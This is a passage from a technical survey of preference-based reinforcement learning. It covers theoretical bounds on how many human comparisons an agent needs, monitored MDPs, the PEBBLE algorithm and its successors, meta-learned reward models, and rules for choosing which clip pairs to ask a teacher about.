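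The number of questions depends heavily on Δ, the teacher's margin over chance. The factor 1/Δ² is 11 for a teacher who is right 80% of the time, 100 at 60% and 2,500 at 52%. No algorithm could avoid this growth, since it also appears in the counting argument. Kong and Yang treat Δ as a constant, on the grounds that a teacher who answers almost at random is no use. That is reasonable when the question is whether a robot landed its flip, but much less so when the teacher must judge small differences in quality. The formula is also no guide to how many questions to plan for in practice. With 50 steps, dim = 10 and an 80% teacher, it gives about 56,000 questions before any constants, ten times what the Atari agents needed.

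In Kong and Yang's own simulations, which used a small tabular world with a linear reward, the agent needed far fewer questions than the formula suggests. It came within 0.02 of the best policy after about 70 questions when it chose them by uncertainty, and after about 200 when it did not. With Δ = 0.05, it came within 0.01 after about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment, although the formula's factor of 1/Δ² alone is 400. With a fixed number of questions, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as Δ rose from 0.02 to 0.1. These are toy problems, but they bear on the third of the 2016 tests, whether choosing questions beats asking at random.

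The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. A common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. Such a unit can stay at zero in every situation seen so far and respond only to the next one, so earlier observations give no information about it. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of functions built from such units can be exponentially larger than the number of features, which makes the bound useless. This is a worst case over every function a network could represent, so training one may take fewer labels. Seven hundred comparisons were enough for some of the 2017 networks, though Kong and Yang's theorem doesn't explain why.

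### Bounds for comparisons

Preference-based methods learn a reward that can take any value, so the teacher's margin over chance has no guaranteed minimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher who compares two episodes whose total rewards differ by a small amount ε picks the better one with probability about ½ + ε/4, a margin of only ε/4. Learning the reward accurately enough to tell such episodes apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

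Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of comparisons between whole episodes that an agent needs to get within ε of the best policy. They assume a Bradley-Terry teacher and a reward that is linear in d known features. The agent first learns how its environment works, without any feedback. It then chooses pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It runs these policies and submits all the resulting pairs of episodes for comparison in one batch. The bound is of order κ²d²/ε², leaving out factors for the episode length and the size of the features and weights.

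The bound on comparisons for Zhan and colleagues' algorithm does not include the number of states or actions. An earlier algorithm by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues required a comparison for every pair of episodes it ran, which meant of order (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² comparisons. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions and d = 10 features, the S²Ad term is 100 million. Zhan and colleagues' agent runs just as many episodes, but the teacher has to make only of order κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

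The second term can be very large as well. It depends on the constant κ = 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ, where r is the largest possible difference in total reward between two episodes. κ is about 5 for r = 1, 150 for r = 5 and 22,000 for r = 10, and the bound contains κ². It grows this quickly because comparisons between very unequal episodes almost always come out the same way, so they hardly distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 12. Short clips may therefore have an advantage besides saving the labeller's time, since two clips of a second or two can differ in total reward by much less than two whole episodes can, although none of these theorems covers clips.

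Zhan and colleagues address this by having the teacher compare two actions in the same state. The exponential then depends on how much reward an agent can lose through a single action if it plays perfectly afterwards, which is usually far less than it can lose over a whole bad episode. But the teacher now has to know what perfect play would lead to after each action, which is hard for someone watching a robot they couldn't control themselves.

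The method also has to search all pairs of policies for the most informative one, and no efficient way to do this is known even for small tabular environments. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search with random sampling. Their agent draws a reward function at random from those that remain plausible, trains on it as though it were true, and compares the resulting behaviour with that of the previous policy. They place no restriction on the environment, but they assume a linear reward and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can solve the task for any reward it is given. The number of labels needed is of order κd³/ε². With κ = 150 and ten features, κd³ is 150,000 and κ²d² is 2.25 million, so removing one factor of κ can reduce the count by far more than an extra factor of d increases it.

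A second version of the algorithm collects episodes in large batches and asks only about the pairs that add most to what earlier comparisons established. Several people can answer a batch at once, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on balancing a pole on a cart, the easiest task in the 2016 proposal, with a scripted teacher supplying the answers. Over ten runs, the agents did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the version that chose its questions did best with far fewer comparisons than the others.

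### Asking while the agent is already at work

The counts so far ignore how badly the agent behaves during training. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) bounds both the number of comparisons and the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses while learning. In each round, the agent runs its newest policy and the previous one. It asks for a comparison only if reward functions drawn at random from the plausible ones disagree about the pair by more than a threshold. Assuming that rewards and transitions are both linear in d known features, the number of comparisons is at most of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε², where ε is now the threshold and B limits the size of the reward weights.

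With a lower threshold, the agent asks for more comparisons and has less regret. Over T rounds, regret is of order T^(1−β) when the number of comparisons is of order T^(2β), for any β up to ½. The table gives both for a million rounds, leaving out constants and the other factors.

| β | Reward lost | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
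| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Wu and Sun take the lower bound from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), which proves it for a special case of their problem. The smallest possible regret thus requires asking for a comparison in every round. If a comparison counts about as much as a unit of lost reward, the best choice is β = 1/3, where both columns grow as T to the power 2/3, the same rate as in bandits with a query cost.

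An agent has to keep asking when its options are almost equally good, but it can stop when the best option is clearly better than the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) studies contextual duelling bandits, in which each round presents a situation, the agent proposes two responses and it can ask a teacher which is better. The reward is again linear in d features. If the best response beats every inferior one by at least Δ in reward, the agent needs only about d²/Δ² comparisons in total, however many rounds it runs. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* gives the same count, capped at one question per round, for an algorithm that doesn't need to know Δ beforehand. Here Δ is a gap between options, not a property of the teacher, but the count again grows rapidly as Δ shrinks. *Towards Optimality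 in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound that depends on the available comparisons and the true reward in the problem at hand, rather than on the hardest possible problem.

A bandit has no later steps, so it models a robot poorly but a language model answering single prompts fairly well. Ji and colleagues adapted their rule to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They applied it to a seven-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 62,000 comparisons. They requested a label only when the model was unsure and otherwise trained it on its own guess. This version used about half the labels and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of standard benchmarks. Halving the labels is useful, but it is far short of the hundredfold reduction envisaged in the 2016 essay.

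### Rewards that are not linear

Nearly all of these counts assume that the reward is linear in d known features. Wu and Sun also give an algorithm for other function classes, but its bounds depend on the eluder dimension, which can be very large for neural networks.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, go further by using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two situations are. A kernel lets the reward be any sufficiently smooth function of the situation. Very wide neural networks behave in some respects like kernel methods, so this result is the closest of these to the reward models people train in practice. In each round the agent runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one bit of feedback on which episode was better. Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the regret grows more slowly than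 the number of rounds K, so the average loss per round goes to zero, and they conclude that K bits of feedback are enough to learn a near-optimal policy.

The speed depends on the smoothness ν of the kernel and the number of inputs d. With β = 1 + 2ν/d, the regret is at most of order K to the power 1 − (β − 1)²/(2β(β + 1)). For ten inputs and ν = 10, the power is 5/6, and halving the average loss takes 64 times as many comparisons. For a rougher function with ν = 2.5, the power is about 0.97, and halving the loss takes about a billion times as many. In the linear setting, where regret grows as the square root of K, it takes four times as many. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve these rates. Their agent also gets an answer in every round, so the theorem addresses how little information each label can contain, not how few labels an agent needs.

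### When seeing a reward costs something, or is impossible

All these bounds assume that the teacher will judge whatever the agent chooses to show. Other work treats access to the reward as part of the problem.

Krueger and colleagues, whose agent incurs a penalty for each reward it sees, note that computing the long-run value of an observation exactly is intractable even in a bandit. They use heuristics instead, which they test in bandits and small tabular worlds. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive planning, which treats the agent's beliefs about the rewards as part of its state. A query is then an ordinary action that changes those beliefs. In some environments, the agent should not skip any queries. In Early Fork, one of the example worlds, the agent faces a choice at the start and every later reward affects the value of that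 choice, so the right policy is to query everywhere.

Kazemipour and colleagues describe a more general model, the monitored Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state. The monitored version adds a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the monitor either passes on a reward or returns a blank, written ⊥. A fixed penalty for each query can be modelled as a monitor action with a negative reward. The random labelling in the 2016 proposal can be modelled as a monitor that passes on the reward with a fixed probability.

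When a reward label is missing, the agent cannot see how well it is doing. A reward of zero still gives it something to learn from, as in a game where points are rare and the agent sees that most moves earn nothing. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also distinguishes missing rewards from the better-known problem of partial observability, in which the agent cannot fully see the state of the world.

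Missing reward labels can undermine a standard way to explore, which is to assume that anything untried is as good as it could possibly be. Usually the agent corrects this assumption when it tries something and sees a disappointing reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which it never does. A small coin is close to the agent and a large one is farther away. The agent sees a coin's reward only after pressing a button that turns monitoring on, and monitoring reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent assigns the same high value to both coins, so it takes the nearer one, sees no reward, keeps its estimate and repeats the choice. It avoids the button because pressing it appears only to lose reward, although that is the only way to find out that the large coin is better. Visible rewards elsewhere do not solve the problem. If every empty tile carries a penalty that grows with the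 distance to the large coin, the optimistic agent still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner.

This trap appears when the visibility of the reward depends on what the agent does or where it is, as when a supervisor watches only the kitchen. Random labelling avoids it because every visit has some chance of revealing the reward, so an optimistic agent just takes longer to correct its estimates. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls the most extreme problems hopeless, for example one in which no reward is ever visible. More exploration cannot help there, since the agent can learn everything about how the world works and still have no evidence about which outcomes are good.

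## Exploring before the first question and reusing old experience

Kong and Yang's theoretical agent explores its world before it asks the teacher any questions. In the 2017 simulated-robot experiments, by contrast, the teacher made a quarter of the comparisons while the robots still moved at random, and those early answers taught the reward model little. A four-legged robot that moves at random mostly twitches on the spot, so the teacher has to compare two clips of twitching. The choice is nearly arbitrary, and even a careful answer gives no information about walking, because neither clip shows any. The cold-start problem is that the reward model needs varied clips to become useful, but the agent's behaviour stays monotonous until the reward model is useful.

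One solution is to begin with human demonstrations, but these are often hard to get. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) proposed two remedies that require no extra work from the teacher. The agent first explores on its own, and later it keeps training on all its past experience. The algorithm, also called PEBBLE, became the usual base for later work on robots. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE.

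### Exploration without a teacher

In the first stage there is no reward model and the teacher does nothing. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖.

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest state to s in the replay buffer, which stores everything the agent has experienced so far, and the bars denote the distance between the two states.

Suppose a state is a position along a corridor, the buffer holds the positions 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0 metres, and k is 3. At 1.15 metres the third-nearest stored position is 0.15 metres away, so the reward is ln 0.15 = −1.9. At 6.1 metres the third-nearest is 4.9 metres away, so the reward is 1.6. k should be larger than 1 because otherwise a single earlier visit can remove the reward for exploring an area. The nearest stored position to 6.1 is 0.1 metres away, so with k = 1 the reward there would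 be −2.3. With k = 3 the reward at the far end of the corridor stays high until the agent has been there a few times.

The formula is a shortcut for maximising the entropy of the visited states, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states it can reach. Entropy depends on the probability of each state, which is very hard to estimate when a state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds. Distances between states are easy to compute, and if a state's k-th nearest neighbour is far away, the agent has seldom been near that state. Lee and colleagues also divide the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady. The stage lasts only 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes of the locomotion tasks.

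### Why old rewards have to be recomputed

After exploring, PEBBLE repeats four steps:

1. The teacher compares a batch of clip pairs from the replay buffer.
2. Three reward models train on all the answers so far, with the same loss as in 2017.
3. The program uses the updated reward model to recompute the reward of every step in the buffer.
4. The agent goes on acting, and trains on random samples from the buffer until the next batch of questions.

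In a run on a two-legged walking task, the teacher makes 1,400 comparisons in ten batches of 140, one batch every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE also has its own rule for choosing which pairs to compare, but the rule made little difference on the simpler tasks.

The fourth step needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience produced by any policy. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. These need far more experience, but a changing reward harms them less. Ibarz and colleagues had already used an off-policy algorithm, DQN, on Atari games. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard choice for simulated robots.

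SAC learns to estimate the future reward that follows each action. As in the Bellman equation, it moves its estimate towards r + γV(s′), where r is the stored reward and γ = 0.99. If the buffer still contains rewards from earlier reward models, those values of r are out of date. Suppose an early reward model gave a robot 0.1 too much per step for lying on its back. The estimated value of lying there indefinitely would then be too high by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, a large error when no single reward can exceed 1. The teacher's next answers may correct the reward model, but the agent keeps training on thousands of old steps with the inflated reward. New steps in the same position have the corrected reward, so the training targets also conflict.

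Relabelling, the third step, removes the contradiction. It takes computing time but no labels, and it also lets the agent learn the task from the exploration stage. Those first 10,000 steps originally carried only the reward for novelty, but after the first batch of answers they carry a predicted task reward. Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that unlabelled transitions could improve this kind of value estimate, and PEBBLE uses them by filling in the missing r with the predicted reward.

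### Results and their budgets

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged cheetah run, a two-legged walker walk, and a four-legged robot called Quadruped walk. A scripted teacher answered the questions. Averaged over ten runs, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well on all three tasks as SAC trained directly on the true reward.

The PEBBLE paper compares its method with Preference PPO, a version of the 2017 method rebuilt with PPO, a more recent on-policy algorithm. Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons, at least as much feedback as PEBBLE, but did not perform as well as PPO trained on the true reward.

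The PEBBLE experiments also included six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. On all six, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward and beat Preference PPO, again with a scripted teacher. The feedback budgets were much larger. Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button took between 2,500 and 10,000 comparisons, while opening a drawer and sweeping a block into a hole took 25,000 or 50,000. At the three to five seconds per answer that people needed in 2017, 50,000 comparisons would take between 42 and 69 hours, which is more than one person would willingly give.

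An experiment on the Quadruped task, using 1,400 comparisons, tested the effect of each part. Relabelling alone improved performance considerably. Adding exploration made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final performance. The results support both ideas, though they come from one task.

The authors themselves taught several behaviours that have no benchmark score, watching one-second clips for at most an hour. They used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole and another 50 to teach a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Teaching Quadruped to wave a front leg and teaching the walker to use both legs took 200 each. The 2017 version of the backflip took about 900 comparisons, but nobody scored the two backflips against each other, and a teacher who knows the algorithm well may give unusually helpful answers.

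### Fewer labels or less practice?

PEBBLE and Preference PPO differ in exploration, learning algorithm and choice of questions, so the performance gap between them does not measure the value of any one of these. PEBBLE uses SAC, which needs less experience than PPO even when both are trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing PEBBLE with SAC trained on the true reward, and Preference PPO with PPO trained on the true reward. This adjusts for how well each algorithm eventually performs, but not for how fast it learns.

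Learning speed matters because the teacher answers on a schedule set in environment steps. An agent that improves quickly shows better behaviour by the third or fourth batch of questions, so the same number of answers covers more of what the finished agent will do. Learning from less practice can therefore also reduce the number of labels required. By itself, less practice barely lowers Christiano's 2016 score, N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F the number of labels. If each comparison counts as one label, 1,400 comparisons add 1.4 million to the score, while a million steps of practice, at about 1,000 steps per episode, add only 1,000.

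A smaller experiment gives the cleanest evidence on labels. When Lee and colleagues added the exploration stage to Preference PPO, it did better on the walker and on Quadruped. The learning algorithm stayed the same, so the gain must come from exploration. But some of it may be unrelated to clearer questions, since an agent that has practised moving has a head start whatever reward it gets next. Giving the same exploration stage to an agent trained on the true reward would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report such a control.

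Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, left exploration out of their Meta-World experiments because it offered no large improvement there. They suggest that a running robot can quickly cover enough of its possible states, while a robot arm has to reach a particular object and do something specific with it. An arm can move through thousands of new positions without touching that object.

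### Exploring after the questions begin

PEBBLE stops rewarding exploration once the teacher starts answering, but several of its successors continue to reward it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reviews a few of them, including RUNE, a 2022 method that gives the agent a bonus for behaviour where its reward models' predictions differ. *SENIOR* (2025) keeps PEBBLE's first stage and then steers exploration towards the kinds of states that people have preferred so far.

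The gains have been uneven. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared RUNE with plain PEBBLE on five tasks, each with a small and a large number of comparisons. RUNE did far better on Quadruped with 500 comparisons and clearly worse at running and pressing a button. The two had the same average score over all ten cases.

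A more ambitious method, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), drops the separate exploration stage. The agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long, and refines the best of them. A sequence scores well if its predicted reward is high, and also if the agent's models disagree about the reward, what would happen or the value of the final state. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Once the feedback budget runs out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

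On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 scripted comparisons, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 61% for RUNE and 63% for the same planner when it did not seek out uncertainty. All the methods had the same feedback budget on each task and the score rewards early success, so the benefit is mainly that the agent needs less practice.

UBP2's ablations are more relevant to the cold-start problem. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about what would happen cut the average from 76.1% to 69.8%, while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward cut it only to 75.5%. On these tasks, the agent gained more from learning how objects move than from seeking situations where it was unsure of the teacher's opinion. Results varied a lot across tasks, and on a running task with camera images, UBP2 did worse than a method without planning.

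### Reward models that learn how the world works

PEBBLE's reward model, like the one from 2017, learns only from the clips that the teacher has compared. REED, a method by Metcalf and colleagues, trains the reward model on everything in the replay buffer by adding a second task. Part of the network predicts an encoding of the next state from the current state and action, which needs no teacher because the buffer already contains the next state. The reward is a linear function of the features the network learns for this prediction.

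The idea is that people judge outcomes, so two different leg movements that both tip the robot over should get similar rewards. A network that has learned to predict falls already represents these movements as similar, so one comparison can inform the reward for many situations that don't appear in any clip.

The table gives scores with a scripted teacher, where 1 means parity with SAC trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over all of training, so slow learning lowers them even if the agent ends up performing well. REED has a distillation version, which only has to match its prediction to the next state's encoding, and a contrastive version, which also has to distinguish the right next state from other states.

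| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | failed | 0.49 |
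| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | failed | 0.65 |
| Sweeping a block | 2,500 | 0.15 | failed | 0.21 |
| Sweeping a block | 10,000 | 0.28 | failed | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues summarise the locomotion results as matching the performance of 500 comparisons with only 50. This is roughly right, since the better version of REED with 50 comparisons beats PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped but falls somewhat short of it on the other two tasks. For Quadruped with 50 comparisons, the abstract reports 83% of true-reward performance, but the table reports 65%.

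This comes close to the second of the 2016 tests, which is whether unlabelled data helps an agent that has the same labels. PEBBLE is a stronger baseline than the one proposed in 2016 because its policy already trains on unlabelled experience, yet REED still tripled PEBBLE's score on the walker with 50 comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues also checked that the gain did not come merely from giving the network something extra to learn. When they replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images, there was almost no gain on the walker with 50 comparisons.

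REED helps less with Meta-World's robot arm tasks than with locomotion. Consecutive observations of the arm look very similar, and the distillation version learned to give every state the same encoding, which is useless but makes the next encoding trivial to predict. The contrastive version cannot do this, but its gains were still smaller than in locomotion. REED also helped Preference PPO less than it helped PEBBLE, because Preference PPO learned slowly and gathered less varied experience. A reward model can learn how the environment works only from what the agent has tried, so REED also depends on good exploration.

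### Starting from earlier tasks

REED starts from scratch on every task. A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer comparisons to learn about doors, and Hejna and Sadigh tested this with meta-learning. They trained a reward model on ten Meta-World tasks to find initial weights that would give accurate predictions after a few training steps on a new task's comparisons. On the new task, the program returns to these initial weights after each batch of answers and adapts them to all the answers so far. An agent that just continued training from the pretrained weights did worse.

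On six new tasks, they allowed between 200 and 2,500 scripted comparisons, a twentieth of what they thought PEBBLE needed. The agent reached close to 100% success on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so little feedback. In three of the tasks, halving the number of comparisons made hardly any difference.

These budgets exclude the comparisons used for pretraining. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons each, or 1.5 million in total. A program generated them all from known rewards, so people didn't have to label them, but a user whose earlier tasks also lacked a reward function would need people to do so. Pretraining saves between 3,800 and 47,500 comparisons on a new task. If every comparison counted equally, the savings would make up for the pretraining only after about 32 new tasks with the largest saving, or almost 400 with the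 smallest.

The smaller budgets made it practical to use a real person. One expert user taught the arm to close a window with 64 answers in about 45 minutes, a task on which PEBBLE failed completely. The user also found the questions easier than PEBBLE's, probably because the pretrained reward model sent the arm towards the window from the start, and a closed window is easy to tell from an open one. But Hejna and Sadigh conclude from a door-closing task, with 100 answers, that pretraining can also keep a reward model too close to earlier tasks. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress on this task, while the pretrained reward model favoured going for the handle first.

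Hejna and Sadigh also transferred policies from simulation to a physical robot arm. In two reaching tasks, the arm ended an average of about 6 centimetres from its target with their method, compared with 10 to 13 with PEBBLE. In two pushing tasks, it left a block an average of 19 and 6 centimetres from its target, compared with 28 and 17 with PEBBLE. Their method improved on PEBBLE in all four tasks, but its averages never met their success thresholds of 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

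*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pretrains the policy instead of the reward model, so that comparisons select among behaviours the agent can already produce. *Preference VLM* (2025) adapts a model that interprets images and text to one task and reuses it on a related one, such as from closing a window to opening it. It matched PEBBLE with a quarter of the human answers. *CLIFT* (2026) uses people's comparisons of 100 pairs of recorded attempts to calibrate a single reward model for a whole set of humanoid robot tasks.

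The largest reported saving is in *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses no human labels on the new task. It starts with 100 human comparisons on each of two or three earlier tasks, which would take less than half an hour at the 2017 pace. The method uses these to train a reward model and a compact representation of how the two clips in a pair differ. It then matches each new pair with earlier pairs whose differences have a similar structure, and gives it the answer that most of those earlier pairs received. It gives less weight to answers when the match is ambiguous or the new pair looks unfamiliar. The rest of the method is PEBBLE's training loop.

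In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, these agents matched or beat agents that trained on the true reward or on scripted comparisons from the new task. Where they did better, it was probably because they started with a reward model that already worked fairly well, while the other agents started from scratch. When the earlier tasks came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly in the same experiments even with 100 extra labels on the new task, but it was pretrained on only a few hundred comparisons instead of 1.5 million.

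Without labels on the new task, though, the agent cannot learn what this user wants. If one person wanted the robot to push a drawer gently and another wanted it done fast, the method would train the same behaviour for both. It works when the new goal is similar enough to the earlier ones to be inferred from them, as is largely true of the benchmark's drawer, door and window tasks.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, study the case in which a user wants the same task done differently, such as closing the drawer from the right. They start from a reward model that already works and adjust it with 20 to 400 new comparisons. With so few comparisons, ordinary further training makes the reward model fit the new answers but lose what it had learned about the original task, so a robot may avoid the left side of the drawer but no longer close it.

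FLoRA therefore freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, the correction is the product of a 256 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 256 matrix, which together have only 8,192 adjustable numbers. With 200 simulated comparisons on a button-pressing task, the agent scored 1,044 on the original reward, compared with 210 after ordinary further training, and also did better on the new preference.

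Marta and colleagues then had a four-legged robot follow a person while keeping to one side. The robot succeeded in 65% of trials with FLoRA and in 10% after ordinary further training. Another method, which trains on altered copies of the labelled clips, succeeded in 75% of trials, but its robot nearly collided in 40%, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

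## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Marta and colleagues adjusted reward models with as few as 20 new comparisons. With so few, an agent can't waste many questions. The third of the 2016 tests is whether an agent that chooses its questions does better than one that asks the same number at random. It did in Kong and Yang's small simulated world, but the reward was linear, so the agent could calculate its own uncertainty. With neural networks, the results are much less consistent, and it is surprisingly hard to do better than random choice.

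### What the best question would be

The value of a question depends on what the agent would do differently after hearing the answer. Let D be the answers so far, and let V(D) be the expected return of the best policy an agent could choose on the strength of them, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible. The expected value of information of a pair of clips q is then

VOI(q) = Σₐ P(a | q, D) · V(D and a) − V(D),

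where the sum runs over the teacher's possible answers a.

Suppose a robot can walk, crawl or lie on its back. Walking is worth 10. Crawling is worth either 4 or 14 with equal probability, an average of 9, so the robot walks. A question that settles the value of crawling raises the expected reward by 2, because half the time the robot will switch to crawling and get 14, and otherwise it will keep walking and get 10, for an average of 12. Now suppose lying down is worth either 1 or 5, again with equal probability. A question that settles this provides just as much information, one bit, and also improves the reward model, but it is worth nothing because the robot will not lie down either way.

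Nobody can compute this quantity for a realistic agent. A million steps of experience, cut into clips of 50 steps, make 20,000 clips and about 200 million pairs. Finding V after each of a pair's two possible answers means training a policy each time, so choosing a single question would take 400 million training runs. Questions also come in batches, and the value of one depends on what else is in the batch. Krueger and colleagues noted that nearly all questions look worthless when scored one at a time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, call the search for optimal questions computationally intractable. Nearly all practical rules leave out the policy and use only the reward model's uncertainty.

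### Rules that can be computed

The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which takes pairs at random from the agent's past behaviour. Most of the alternatives also start with a random batch of candidate pairs, but then give each a score and send only the highest-scoring ones to the teacher. Three common scores use the probability p that the teacher will prefer the first clip, as predicted by several reward models:

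- Disagreement is the variance of p across the models. This was the 2017 rule.
- Entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest, at one bit, when p is 0.5. Lee and colleagues take p from a single reward model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, take the average over many.
- Information gain is the entropy of the average p minus the average of the models' separate entropies. It measures how much the answer should reveal about which model is right.

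The teacher's answers are partly random, so some uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the right reward model. The last rule subtracts this uncertainty. The table applies the three rules to three pairs of clips and three equally plausible reward models.

| Pair | Predicted p | Average p | Disagreement | Entropy, bits | Information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
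| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.034 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Each rule picks a different pair. Entropy picks A, which might show two almost identical clips. All three models give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, so the answer would not help show which model is right. Disagreement picks B, where the predictions are most spread out. Information gain picks C, because one of its two possible answers would be strong evidence about which model is right. Two of the models give the second clip almost no chance of being preferred, so if the teacher prefers it, the probability that the third model is right rises from 33% to 95%.

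That last advantage depends on a reliable teacher. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a surprising answer may be a mistake, so the information gain falls to 0.13 bits for C and 0.12 for B.

A batch of the most uncertain pairs may also contain many that are nearly identical. Coverage sampling tries to avoid this by choosing pairs that differ from one another. In the B-Pref version, the program joins the states of both clips in a pair into one list of numbers and measures the distance between lists. It then picks pairs one by one so that no candidate is far from a chosen pair. Hybrid rules first keep the most uncertain candidates and then choose pairs from among them that differ from one another.

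### A mixed record

In one of their 2017 ablations, Christiano and colleagues replaced their disagreement rule with random choice and found that the rule had made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit from the rule in Atari and went back to uniform sampling. Kong and Yang cite that Atari paper in support of active questioning, but its results don't support it. The PEBBLE paper reports that choosing comparisons by disagreement or by entropy helped the four-legged Quadruped learn to walk, but didn't help on the simpler walker and cheetah tasks.

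Lee and colleagues made the broadest early comparison of these rules, using PEBBLE as the learning algorithm, but again only on Quadruped. Over ten runs, disagreement and entropy did better than the other rules. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often a teacher called ties when allowed to, with a budget of 2,000 comparisons. The uncertainty-based rules drew more ties than the others and still produced better agents. This is somewhat unexpected because a tie seems to provide little information, though it does train the reward model to give the two clips about the same total. They suggest that uncertain pairs are informative enough to make up for the ties.

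The standard scripted teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference, while a person would often guess when two clips are nearly equal. Comparisons between nearly equal clips are therefore more useful with this teacher than they would be with a person. The clearest early evidence for choosing which comparisons to ask for comes from one robot trained with this teacher.

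The timing of comparison requests seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues tested equal batches against two other schedules, one that doubled the first batch and shrank later ones, and one that halved the first batch and enlarged later ones. With the same total number of comparisons, neither alternative brought a large gain in most environments.

### Better estimates of uncertainty

The results may be weak because a few neural networks give a poor estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Three networks trained on much the same answers may make the same mistake about a clip, and their predictions will then agree even though they are all wrong.

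Zhou and Biyik tested a more principled estimate with PreferenceEKF, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights of one network. For a network with 5,000 weights, recording how all the weights vary together would take a table of 25 million numbers. PreferenceEKF lets the weights vary only along 200 directions, which reduces the table to 40,000 numbers. It finds these directions from how the weights moved during a short warm-up on eight comparisons. After each new answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It can then draw 100 plausible reward models from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of each candidate question.

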